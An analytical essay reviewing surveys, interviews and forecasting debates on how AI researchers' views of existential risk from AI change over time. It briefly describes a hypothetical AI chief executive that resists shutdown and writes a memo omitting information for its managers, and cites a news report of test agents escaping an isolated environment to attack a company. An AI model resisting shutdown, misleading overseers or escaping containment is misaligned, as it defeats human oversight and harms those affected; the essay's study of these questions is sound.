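Repeated surveys can show whether opinion in the field is changing. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions that year were the same as in 2016 and 2022. The group collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

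| Year of answers | Respondents | Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | Median probability of extinction or something similarly bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

High-level machine intelligence here means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The dates combine many individual forecasts, all of which assume that science continues without major disruption.

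The risk figures for 2016 and 2022 are the probability that advanced AI's long-run effect will be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The 2023 and 2024 figures are for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The change of wording probably matters little, because AI Impacts used four versions of the question in 2023 and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other, according to its *FAQ*. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions a survey by other researchers that found a lower median, 2%, on a similar question.

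From 2016 to 2023, the expected date moved 14 years closer, but the median risk estimate didn't change. Over the next 14 months, the date moved another five years closer and the risk estimate doubled. As Carlsmith's calculation showed, a researcher can change one a lot and the other very little without contradicting themselves.

Carlsmith's report and many other careful arguments that AI poses an existential risk came out between 2016 and 2022, but the typical researcher's estimate of the risk did not change. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade the field by argument. It could mean that the arguments failed, or that most researchers never read them.

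The later doubling of the median, from 5% to 10%, is a smaller change than it looks, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and a few respondents can move the median from one to the other. AI Impacts reported that between a third and a half of participants gave 10% or more in 2023, depending on the question. In 2024, 51% did, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article about the results on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The average rose much less than the median, from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in 2024. The 2023 average comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which compared the researchers' answers with estimates from language models.

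Kauk's figures also give some idea of how rare complete rejection is. The middle 90% of the 2023 answers run from 0% to 70%, so at least one researcher in twenty put the risk at zero or very close to it. That is a small group, but a researcher who answered 5% may still give the question no further thought.

Support for AI safety work rose well before the median risk estimate did. In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. The figure was 68% in a separate survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and in AI Impacts' 2024 survey 72% wanted more safety research. Part of the reason may be that "safety" is a broad term. In the 2021 survey it included making systems more robust and trustworthy, which people who dismiss existential risk can also support.

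Higher risk estimates also did not bring agreement on slowing down. When respondents were asked in 2024 which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk, unprompted, as their main concern. A researcher can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes, which 83% of the 2024 respondents considered a substantial or extreme concern.

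### Changed minds and changed samples

AI Impacts invites recent authors to each survey rather than following the same individuals, so the results can shift without anyone changing their mind. For example, suppose 47% of established researchers would put the risk at 10% or more, and 60% of newcomers would. Adding newcomers until they make up 30% of respondents would raise the overall share to 51% and the median from 5% to 10%.

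The jump in expected dates is harder to explain by turnover among researchers. Most of it came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when forecasts for full automation of labour also moved, from 2164 to 2116. A field doesn't replace enough of its members in little more than a year to produce changes of that size, unless the newcomers hold very different views. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and many researchers probably saw what it could do and revised their forecasts. This suggests that events can change researchers' minds about how fast AI will progress. The evidence that anything changed their minds about existential risk is much weaker.

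Low response rates add to the uncertainty. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it could use 1,580. People with strong views on AI risk might be more likely to answer, or might be tired of the subject. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the differences they could observe, but those didn't include the opinions of people who never replied. The 2024 survey also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

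Question wording can affect forecasts more than years of progress do, so surveys can only be safely compared when the wording stays the same. In 2024, respondents gave 2042 as the date by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. That 56-year gap is about three times as large as the change in the first forecast since 2016, and AI Impacts doesn't have a full explanation for it.

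By surveying the same people repeatedly, researchers could tell whether a shift in the results came from people changing their minds or from a change in who was surveyed. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with a panel of AI experts. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers forecasts from April and May 2026, in which the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. A similar panel on existential risk would show who had changed their mind. To learn whether an argument was responsible, the organisers would also have to show it to some members and not others.

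The AI Impacts series also stops before some events that might have changed dismissers' minds. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. That October, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 7.8% thought it not at all plausible. With so few respondents, the 30.4% figure could easily be off by nine points in either direction. The poll also asked about a "major risk", which is a weaker claim than extinction. It can't show whether the attack changed anyone's mind, because nobody had asked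 researchers the same question beforehand.

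## One-to-one conversations with AI researchers

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, talked to each of 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes in February and March 2022, and later emailed most of them to ask whether the conversation had made a difference. Field, by contrast, gave researchers a few minutes' reading and did not contact them again. According to *Interviews*, the website that presents the results, Gates selected 92 of the 97 at random from 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. The other five came through recommendations.

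Random selection didn't remove every bias. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) explains that the 11 people whose transcripts were released first had answered a cold email and were paid. Anyone who disliked the sound of the project could ignore the email. The 97 researchers were also young, with a median age of 30. Thirty-eight were doctoral students and only three were full professors.

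### Two arguments about an AI chief executive

Gates asked the researchers what excited and worried them about AI, described the progress of deep learning since 2012, and asked whether this progress would ever lead to systems that could replace people in every current job. Three-quarters said at some point in the conversation that it would, though many of them expected it to take more than 50 years. Among the 22% who thought it would never happen, the most common reason was that they couldn't see it coming from current progress. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so fewer researchers might say this now.

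Gates then presented the alignment argument, which holds that a highly intelligent system will fail to optimise exactly what its designers intended and that this is dangerous. The example was an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects, wishes that researchers find hard to translate into mathematical objectives.

The argument about instrumental incentives, a version of instrumental convergence, built on the same example. The AI chief executive notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If it needs human approval and its managers want a one-page memo, it can write one that leaves things out.

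| Argument | Called it valid at some point | Never called it valid | No response | Called it invalid at some point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 55 | 40 | 2 | 58 |
| Instrumental incentives | 55 | 36 | 6 | 51 |

The categories overlap because many people said different things at different points. At least 18 researchers both accepted and rejected the alignment argument in the same conversation, and at most 37 accepted it without rejecting it. Some who did both may have changed their minds as they talked, while others may have accepted only part of the argument.

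Those who rejected the alignment argument often said that normal AI development would solve the problem, or that testing would catch failures before release. Others said that designers wouldn't write such an objective, that alignment needn't be perfect, or that humans have alignment problems too. Those who objected to the second argument usually said that designers would avoid creating the incentive and that people or other AI systems would supervise. Most of these replies, like most of Carlsmith's remaining doubts, concern what people will do. Seventeen researchers said they worried more about misuse, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

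A researcher's specialism may have affected whether they accepted the alignment argument. Among those working on computer vision, 57% never accepted it, compared with 30% of those working on reinforcement learning. People in reinforcement learning train systems by specifying a reward, and many have presumably watched a system earn it in a way they didn't want. But each group had only about 20 people, and other specialisms showed no clear pattern.

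The interviews also bear on Field's suggestion that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Just over half of those who hadn't heard of alignment accepted the alignment argument (30 people), compared with nearly two-thirds of those who had (25 people). So a short explanation was enough to win some agreement from many newcomers, but nearly half of them still didn't accept the argument.

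Researchers could also agree with these arguments without believing in existential risk. Each argument concluded that the behaviour would be "dangerous", which a researcher could take to mean only an expensive accident.

### What the researchers said had changed

In the later interviews Gates asked whether the researcher had changed their mind about anything. The records contain an answer for 58 people, of whom 24 (41%) said yes, 22 said no and 12 were ambiguous. The true share for the whole group is probably lower than 41%, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved or frustrated. If none of the other 39 changed their minds, the share was 25%.

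Researchers who changed their minds about "anything" did not necessarily change them about risk. Thirty researchers said at some point that AI able to do every job would never arrive, and nine of them also gave a date for it in the same conversation. Gates and a colleague checked four of these cases and found that each researcher gave the date after saying "never", which suggests that they had revised their view. They would then have changed their minds about a premise of the argument, but someone can expect such AI in 200 years and still dismiss the risk.

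At the end of July, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers and got 82 replies. Of those who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to do something new at work.

Gates didn't ask the researchers which way their beliefs had moved. Those who had accepted the alignment argument were, if anything, less likely to report a lasting effect (21 of 47, compared with 21 of the other 35). The gap could easily be due to chance, but if a lasting effect usually meant greater concern, it would probably be more common among those who had accepted the argument. Some of those who hadn't accepted it may have reported a lasting effect because they found the discussion interesting or came away with clearer reasons for disagreeing.

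Gates asked many interviewees whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 with a recorded answer, 13 were potentially interested, though most of these wanted to learn more first or needed a specific research question or some incentive. None of the 13 later reported a new action. Twelve other interviewees did, of whom seven had said no in the interview and five had no recorded answer.

Eleven of the 13 interested researchers answered the follow-up, and none had acted. At the overall rate of 15%, that would happen by chance about one time in six, so this result alone doesn't show that interest fails to predict action. The two questions may also have measured different things. Gates came to suspect that researchers took the first to ask whether they were free to take on a project close to their existing work, whereas a "new action" could be much smaller, such as involving a colleague.

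Some of the researchers who weren't interested said they would need to see examples of the danger in current systems. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may be the kind of example they had in mind, although no one seems to have gone back to ask them.

### What the follow-up cannot settle

Gates had no control group. Researchers who never took part might also have said six months later that their beliefs about AI had changed, since they too had been reading papers and watching new systems appear. Gates could have estimated the effect of the interviews by randomly choosing some willing researchers to interview later and asking both groups the same questions in July.

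Gates also didn't ask for probabilities before and after the conversation, so a "lasting effect" could mean that someone went from 1% to 10%, or that they stayed at 1% and remembered the memo example. The direct question was open to the response substitution that Graham and Coppock described. And because Gates had made the case and then asked the question, some researchers may have said yes out of politeness.

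The classification of answers is uncertain too. One assistant tagged most of the transcripts, with help from Gates. The tagger could see the rest of a transcript when judging whether the researcher had accepted an argument, and Gates did not check all the tags. This matters most for the table above and less for the follow-up, where researchers answered yes or no themselves.

Because 95% of those contacted replied, the results can't be explained by only satisfied people answering. Politeness can't fully explain them either, since 40 of the 82 said the interview had no lasting effect on their beliefs. People who had said in the interview that they had changed their minds were also more likely to report a lasting effect months later, with a correlation of 0.49 among the 50 people who had answered both questions. The correlation may partly reflect a tendency to stay consistent, or to please Gates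 both times, but an answer given only to be polite during the call would be a poor predictor of what someone said six months later.

The interviews suggest that after a good conversation, many researchers feel that it affected their thinking, and a minority say they acted on it. It is still unknown whether these conversations make them think existential risk is more likely.

### Agreement without a change of plan

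Marius Hobbhahn reached a similar view less systematically. As a student in Tübingen, he discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, most of them doctoral students. Some conversations were long, and others were brief exchanges beside a poster titled "AI safety introduction—questions welcome". In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) reports that most people were more open than he had expected. They asked questions and often wanted to know how they could contribute, but even those who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they did.

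Hobbhahn thought this was understandable, because doctoral students need publications and alignment was not an established academic field. Many students preferred to redescribe their existing work to sound more like AI safety, and he admits he did the same.

Hobbhahn later spoke more often to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, and found them much more receptive, but he estimated that probably fewer than one in ten began spreading the message or meaningfully changed what they did. Gates's figure of 15% has a margin of error from about 9% to 24%, so the two estimates may not be far apart. However, they concern different audiences, and Hobbhahn's is an impression rather than a count.

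### Technical arguments and the claim they leave out

Hobbhahn found that academics took him less seriously when he opened with existential risk. They suspected him of wanting attention or of attempting a Pascal's mugging. He did better by starting with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of explaining a neural network's outputs, and asking what might go wrong if a much more powerful system had the same problem.

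Gates and Collin Burns found a similar preference when they tested introductory materials in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). They gave about 28 conference authors eight essays and talks, roughly three and a half hours of material. Participants rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

Participants preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers. Jacob Steinhardt's posts on ways of thinking about future AI systems ranked first, followed by Gates's talk on the interviews and an essay in which Sam Bowman urged language-processing researchers to engage with safety. Essays by John Schulman and Stuart Russell ranked in the middle. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment might be hard ranked near the bottom, and Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI ranked last. In their comments, participants objected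 to philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

The exact ranking is uncertain. On average, people rated how much they liked Steinhardt's posts at 5.7 out of 7 and Gates's talk at 5.4, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone received the materials in the same order and could see who had made them, which could have affected the ratings. Some may also have rated a talk generously because one of the people running the study gave it. The gap between the top and the bottom of the list is harder to explain by chance or bias, and it matches what Hobbhahn saw.

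The more serious problem is that Gates and Burns measured approval and didn't ask whether the materials had changed participants' views of existential risk. One commenter pointed out that the least popular pieces, by Cotra and Carlsmith, were perhaps the most direct about that risk. A piece can score well on agreement by leaving out the disputed claim. For example, a researcher may agree that large neural networks will surprise their makers and still think extinction is no more likely than before.

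Hobbhahn's method carries the same risk, because he generally avoided the subject unless people asked. When a reader asked whether he had convinced many people that existential risk was non-negligible, he said this probably hadn't happened in a first conversation. He thought several people had decided during that conversation that the argument deserved a closer look, and had found it more plausible over time. That fits the idea that a first conversation mainly affects whether someone takes the question seriously. But he didn't follow up with everyone, and he would be more likely to hear from people who had been convinced.

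Technical framing partly avoids the subject, but it gives machine-learning researchers claims they can check for themselves. It is harder to get from a fault in today's systems to the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and anyone trying to change a person's mind about existential risk eventually has to argue for that step.

No single framing is likely to suit everyone. An academic who had spoken to 30 to 50 faculty members told Hobbhahn in a reply that left-leaning colleagues responded more to concerns about bias and concentrated power, while libertarians responded to concerns about censorship and military misuse. He found conservatives often surprisingly receptive to concerns about existential risk, which he attributed to a sense that civilisation is fragile.

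### Listening, friendliness and status

Gates compares these conversations to therapy, in which the relationship between two people affects how openly they talk, however good the arguments are. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates says that a friendly manner, a good knowledge of AI and the safety arguments, and a position at Stanford probably helped in the interviews. Gates also suspects that the interviewer has to belong to the researcher's world, perhaps as a colleague or a graduate student.

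Hobbhahn began by trying to convince people and later tried only to explain why some researchers were worried, which left listeners free to draw their own conclusions. He says trying to convince people made him less willing to listen to criticism, because it assumed he was right, and made most conversations feel like failures, because few people reorganise their lives after one chat. He compares the listener's experience to a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses.

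Listening also helped the interviewers. Academics pointed out missing steps in Hobbhahn's reasoning and told him about technical work he hadn't known, and he says his explanations improved as a result. Gates also found gaps in their own understanding during the interviews. Mercier and Sperber would expect argument to work well under these conditions. However, neither interviewer compared patient conversations with pushy ones, so their advice rests only on experience.

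These conversations give conflicting evidence about how career stage affects receptiveness. Hobbhahn found students the most receptive and postdoctoral researchers and professors the most dismissive, though he had spoken to only a handful of professors. He suggests that senior people were more dismissive because they had built their status on their present field, had less reason to defer to a student, and had seen many waves of excitement about AI end in disappointment. The last reason is a reasonable ground for doubt.

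Gates also thought that established researchers would be harder to persuade because their views are more settled. But in the interviews, age made little difference to whether people accepted the arguments. Those who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index, a measure based on how often a researcher's papers are cited, and tended to come from higher-ranked universities. Gates examined many such relationships without correcting for the number tested, so some could have appeared by chance. These findings are also compatible with Gates's view, since a well-read professor may already accept an argument and still be unlikely to change their mind in an hour.

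### Conversations that went badly

Interviewers know less about their failures, partly because people who dislike a conversation tend to leave it. Gates noticed frustration among some researchers who thought human-level AI would never arrive or who rejected both arguments, and often skipped later questions to spare them. To someone who doesn't believe human-level AI will arrive, discussing whether an AI chief executive would resist shutdown can seem pointless. Gates and a colleague concluded that this disbelief often reflects a larger difference in worldview, and that interviewers should discuss it directly before moving on to risk.

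Jumping to the worst outcome was another common mistake. A reader of Hobbhahn's post described people recoiling because they couldn't see how the speaker had got from present technology to catastrophe. Hobbhahn sympathised, saying he is sceptical of claims that nuclear power stations or fertiliser will end civilisation, mainly because he can't think of a detailed mechanism.

He also warns against dismissing a weak objection just because it has a familiar answer, since the researcher may be thinking about the subject for the first time. Asking someone to abandon their research for alignment is unreasonable when their next job depends on publications in their present field. He had more success suggesting a nearby topic, such as reward design to someone who worked on reinforcement learning. This was a good way to get people involved, which is different from changing what they believe about the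 risk.

### A sceptic's account of one call

These reports all come from the people doing the persuading. *AI Safety* (2024), a blog post by a computer scientist, describes a call from the sceptic's point of view. Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre, two safety researchers and activists, had invited calls from people who had heard some of the arguments but didn't see how AI could take control from humanity. The computer scientist volunteered, enjoyed the conversation and remained sceptical.

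The author praised the format because Ladish and Tyre made specific arguments and seemed most interested in which premises sounded plausible. The three mostly agreed about the present state of the world but disagreed about what would follow from it. Much of the conversation concerned coordination. The author doubted that AI systems would greatly outperform existing groups of people such as companies, since groups of AI systems might suffer the same friction that slows human organisations. Someone answering this doubt would have to show that direct access to one another's memories, faster communication or shared goals would remove that friction. The question is close to a crux because the answer bears directly on whether AI could overpower humanity.

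Other doubts were harder to address in a call. The author thought that the case depended mainly on philosophical argument, that few of its empirical questions could be answered in advance, and that people forecast badly. The author had thought little about the philosophy and so relied on what experts seemed to believe. Another good argument from two activists does little to persuade someone in that position, though a visible change of opinion among researchers might persuade them.

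The call still prompted the author to ask for reading recommendations, collect many more, and work through an introduction by Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. The author called it "useful and even-handed" but disputed two of its claims about superintelligence. Such a person might truthfully answer Gates's follow-up question by reporting a lasting effect on their beliefs, even if they had not become any more worried. The author had volunteered and was curious from the start, so someone firmly dismissive of the risk might not have kept reading.

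### Arkose and more recent work

Gates later founded Arkose, an organisation that offered similar calls to experienced machine-learning professionals. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held calls with 311 people. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96% of people had only one. Staff introduced the catastrophic risks, discussed research close to the person's own work, and suggested jobs, funding or training.

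Of those who gave feedback straight after a first call, 78% said it had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, so about 40% of everyone called said this. Most reported a small effect. Arkose reported that among the first 86 people to answer, 62% expected the call to speed up their involvement by up to three months, 14% expected three to twelve months, and three people described a significant change of trajectory.

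These were predictions made soon after a pleasant conversation, and Gates's interviews had already shown that stated interest could be a poor guide to action. When Arkose applied for more funding after 223 calls, only 12 people had answered its six-month survey. Five of them had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. These results are encouraging, but people who had taken action were probably more likely to respond. In contrast, nearly everyone answered Gates's follow-up, and most reported no new action.

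Arkose also reached few people who dismissed the risk outright. Its staff emailed conference authors who seemed likely to benefit, and only 2.3% responded. Arkose judged that 46% of the people it called through this outreach had no prior knowledge of AI safety, and another 25% were sympathetic but largely unfamiliar with it. Most of its other calls came through referrals, often from organisations already concerned with AI safety. Its results are therefore better evidence about introducing the subject to curious researchers than about persuading hostile ones.

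Feedback from later calls gives a rough indication of how much the results depended on Gates personally. Victoria Brook, who took over the calls in 2024, had a background in medicine and neuroscience. Of 38 people who gave feedback after speaking to her, 76% reported an acceleration, compared with 79% of those who had spoken to Gates. So an interviewer may not need a research position in AI for the call to go well. The response rate to invitations fell from 2.9% to 1.7%, but Arkose had already contacted the most promising people on its list, and Brook worked in a time zone less convenient for Americans.

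Arkose's staff acknowledged that their aim might be too ambitious, since changing research direction in mid-career is hard and most people received only one call. Arkose's running costs came to about $1,000 a call. In May 2025 it appealed for money to stay open, and it closed soon afterwards because it couldn't find any.

Nobody appears to have repeated Gates's interviews with better measurements. Meier et al. (2026) conducted 13 interviews, with questions before and after, to study what they call risk denial, a bias that leads people to overlook the harms of AI. The themes they found included jobs and privacy, and they describe their results as preliminary. Their definition would also poorly fit many of Gates's interviewees, who gave reasons for doubting the arguments and may have been right.

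The journalist Jasmine Sun has held off-the-record interviews with people who build AI. According to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, almost every researcher she asked for advice for an ordinary 17-year-old had none, and expected few jobs to remain. Researchers may therefore be more candid in private than in public, but these worries were about jobs, and Sun was asking what they believed without trying to change their minds.

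## Long structured debates between sceptics and worried experts

Gates's interviews and most of Arkose's calls lasted an hour or less, which may be too short to change anyone's mind about existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice given people who disagreed much longer to argue. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 169 people exchanged written arguments for four months, and in 2023 it had 22 people work together for eight weeks. Unlike Gates's interviewees, participants in both projects gave probabilities, so their forecasts show how far and in which direction they moved.

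### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts in scored tournaments. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons.

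Forecasting tournaments normally pay people for being right, but nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. For questions about years after 2030, the institute therefore asked participants to give their own forecasts and predict other people's, and rewarded those whose predictions of other people's forecasts came closest. It also paid bonuses for persuasive explanations, so anyone with a strong argument about AI had a financial reason to share it.

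The two groups were further apart on AI, in percentage points, than on any other risk. These are the medians for the superforecasters and for about 30 AI experts:

| Forecast | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
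| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Four months of argument did little to close these gaps. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few minds changed, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

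Most of the disagreement remained when both groups assumed that powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or would transform the world to a similar degree. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is rough, because the later question did not say that AI had to cause the extinction. In the teams' written summaries, doubters argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI could use engineered pathogens or technologies not yet invented, and might need to succeed only once.

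The groups agreed much more about what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. A superforecaster who put extinction from AI at 0.38% could still think that AI risk should get extra money, because that figure was higher than for any other cause of extinction and little money was going to AI risk. If the aim is more work on AI safety, closing the gap in probabilities may matter less than it seems.

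### Why the tournament changed so few minds

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because nobody would check their forecasts for 2100 and embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants would be.

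Both observations have other explanations. Someone who thinks the danger comes from systems far beyond today's should give low figures for 2030 and high ones for 2100. People can also misjudge others' opinions because of the company they keep. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, admitted that he had spent so long on the forum LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and he wasn't ready to argue with them.

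McCluskey, whom Scott Alexander quotes at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, puts much of the blame on the format. The organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions and asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. McCluskey would have preferred to argue about a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with a man who found it very mysterious how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the man had several similar doubts that they never discussed.

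Other participants, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, had similar complaints. One said that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and that most of his dozen teammates were anonymous. Another doubted that comment threads could change anyone's mind on such a complex subject. More than half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament shows that money and a long exchange of written comments aren't enough to change minds, but these problems make it a weak test of patient argument.

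The experts may also have been unusual. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he dealt with only a fraction of the participants.

Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on the format in which people answer. In a survey of the public, the institute found that people who answered in odds gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee expected a much smaller effect among the tournament's participants, most of whom had thought about the risks or were used to probabilities, but the institute hadn't tested this.

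At least one onlooker changed his estimate. Alexander had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, but lowered it to between 20% and 25% after reading that so many careful superforecasters disagreed. He said this was as low as his intuition would go. He might have lowered it further if he hadn't also read their arguments, as relayed by McCluskey, and found them poor.

### Whose short-term forecasts were better

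If one side had forecast recent events much better, an outsider would have a reason to trust its forecasts for 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the groups' scores.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On three tests of language models, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, the superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that occurred, and the experts 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. AI systems then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening so soon at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. The superforecasters had expected it in 2035 and the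 experts in 2030.

The experts therefore gave each of these results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This is evidence for the experts' picture of AI progress, but weaker evidence than four independent successes would be, because the same progress in language models probably produced all four results.

Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate on the resolved questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk, so neither group can claim that better forecasters tend to share its view.

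The second half of that result matters more for the debate, since people defer to superforecasters on AI mainly because of their short-term record. But the test may have suited cautious forecasters. Individual participants did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that move slowly. Expecting little to happen helps with such questions, and the two sides disagree partly about whether it also helps with AI.

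### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute's next project, an adversarial collaboration, avoided many of the tournament's problems. In this kind of project, opponents agree on methods and look together for what would settle their dispute. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants focused on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives a full account, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

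The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

The participants argued on a forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Before the project, the sceptics read *Most Important Century*, a series by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and other material on existential risk that Open Philanthropy's staff suggested. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The median sceptic worked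 on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics therefore saw far more of the case for existential risk than most researchers ever will.

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
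| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but by only about 8% in log-odds. At the start, the median sceptic's odds were 1 to 999 and the median concerned participant's were 1 to 3, which differ by a factor of 333 (ln 333 = 5.81). At the end, the odds were about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, which differ by a factor of 208 (ln 208 = 5.34).

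The log-odds figure better indicates how much evidence people responded to. The sceptics' median odds rose by a factor of only 1.2, and even that may not reflect a real shift in the group. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, a sixth raised his only to correct a typing error, and four lowered theirs. The group's mean fell.

The concerned group moved more consistently. Six lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one, but most of the six did not attribute the change to the sceptics' arguments. Three said that governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected. One of these three went from 60% to 30% and another from 25% to 20%, the same change as in the group's median. A fourth cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. A fifth had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to a takeover by AI, which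 is still a bad outcome, and the sixth gave no reason.

People are poor judges of why they changed their minds, so arguments may have contributed more than these explanations suggest. The project also had no control group, so nobody can separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news at the time, when GPT-4 had just come out and prominent figures in AI were signing public warnings.

### Four explanations for the remaining disagreement

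Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the two sides disagreed because they hadn't understood each other. Some readers of the tournament results had suspected that the superforecasters never digested the arguments, and others that the experts talked only to people who agreed with them. The evidence from the collaboration counts moderately against both ideas. Participants could summarise the other side's case well, both during the project and in later surveys, and they still disagreed. This is evidence against the view that sceptics of this kind mainly need a better explanation.

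The debate is weaker evidence about people who dismiss the risk, because the organisers chose sceptics who had already written careful reasons for their views and were willing to collaborate. Several of these sceptics described a 1% chance of catastrophe as alarmingly high. A researcher who has never read the argument for AI risk might learn more from it than they did.

Different expectations about the next few years don't seem to be the main reason the groups disagreed. On most of the questions they examined, they still disagreed after assuming that a particular development would happen by 2030. Faster economic growth and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes. This helps explain why a superforecaster could be ten years off about the Mathematical Olympiad and feel little pressure to change their estimate of the risk of extinction.

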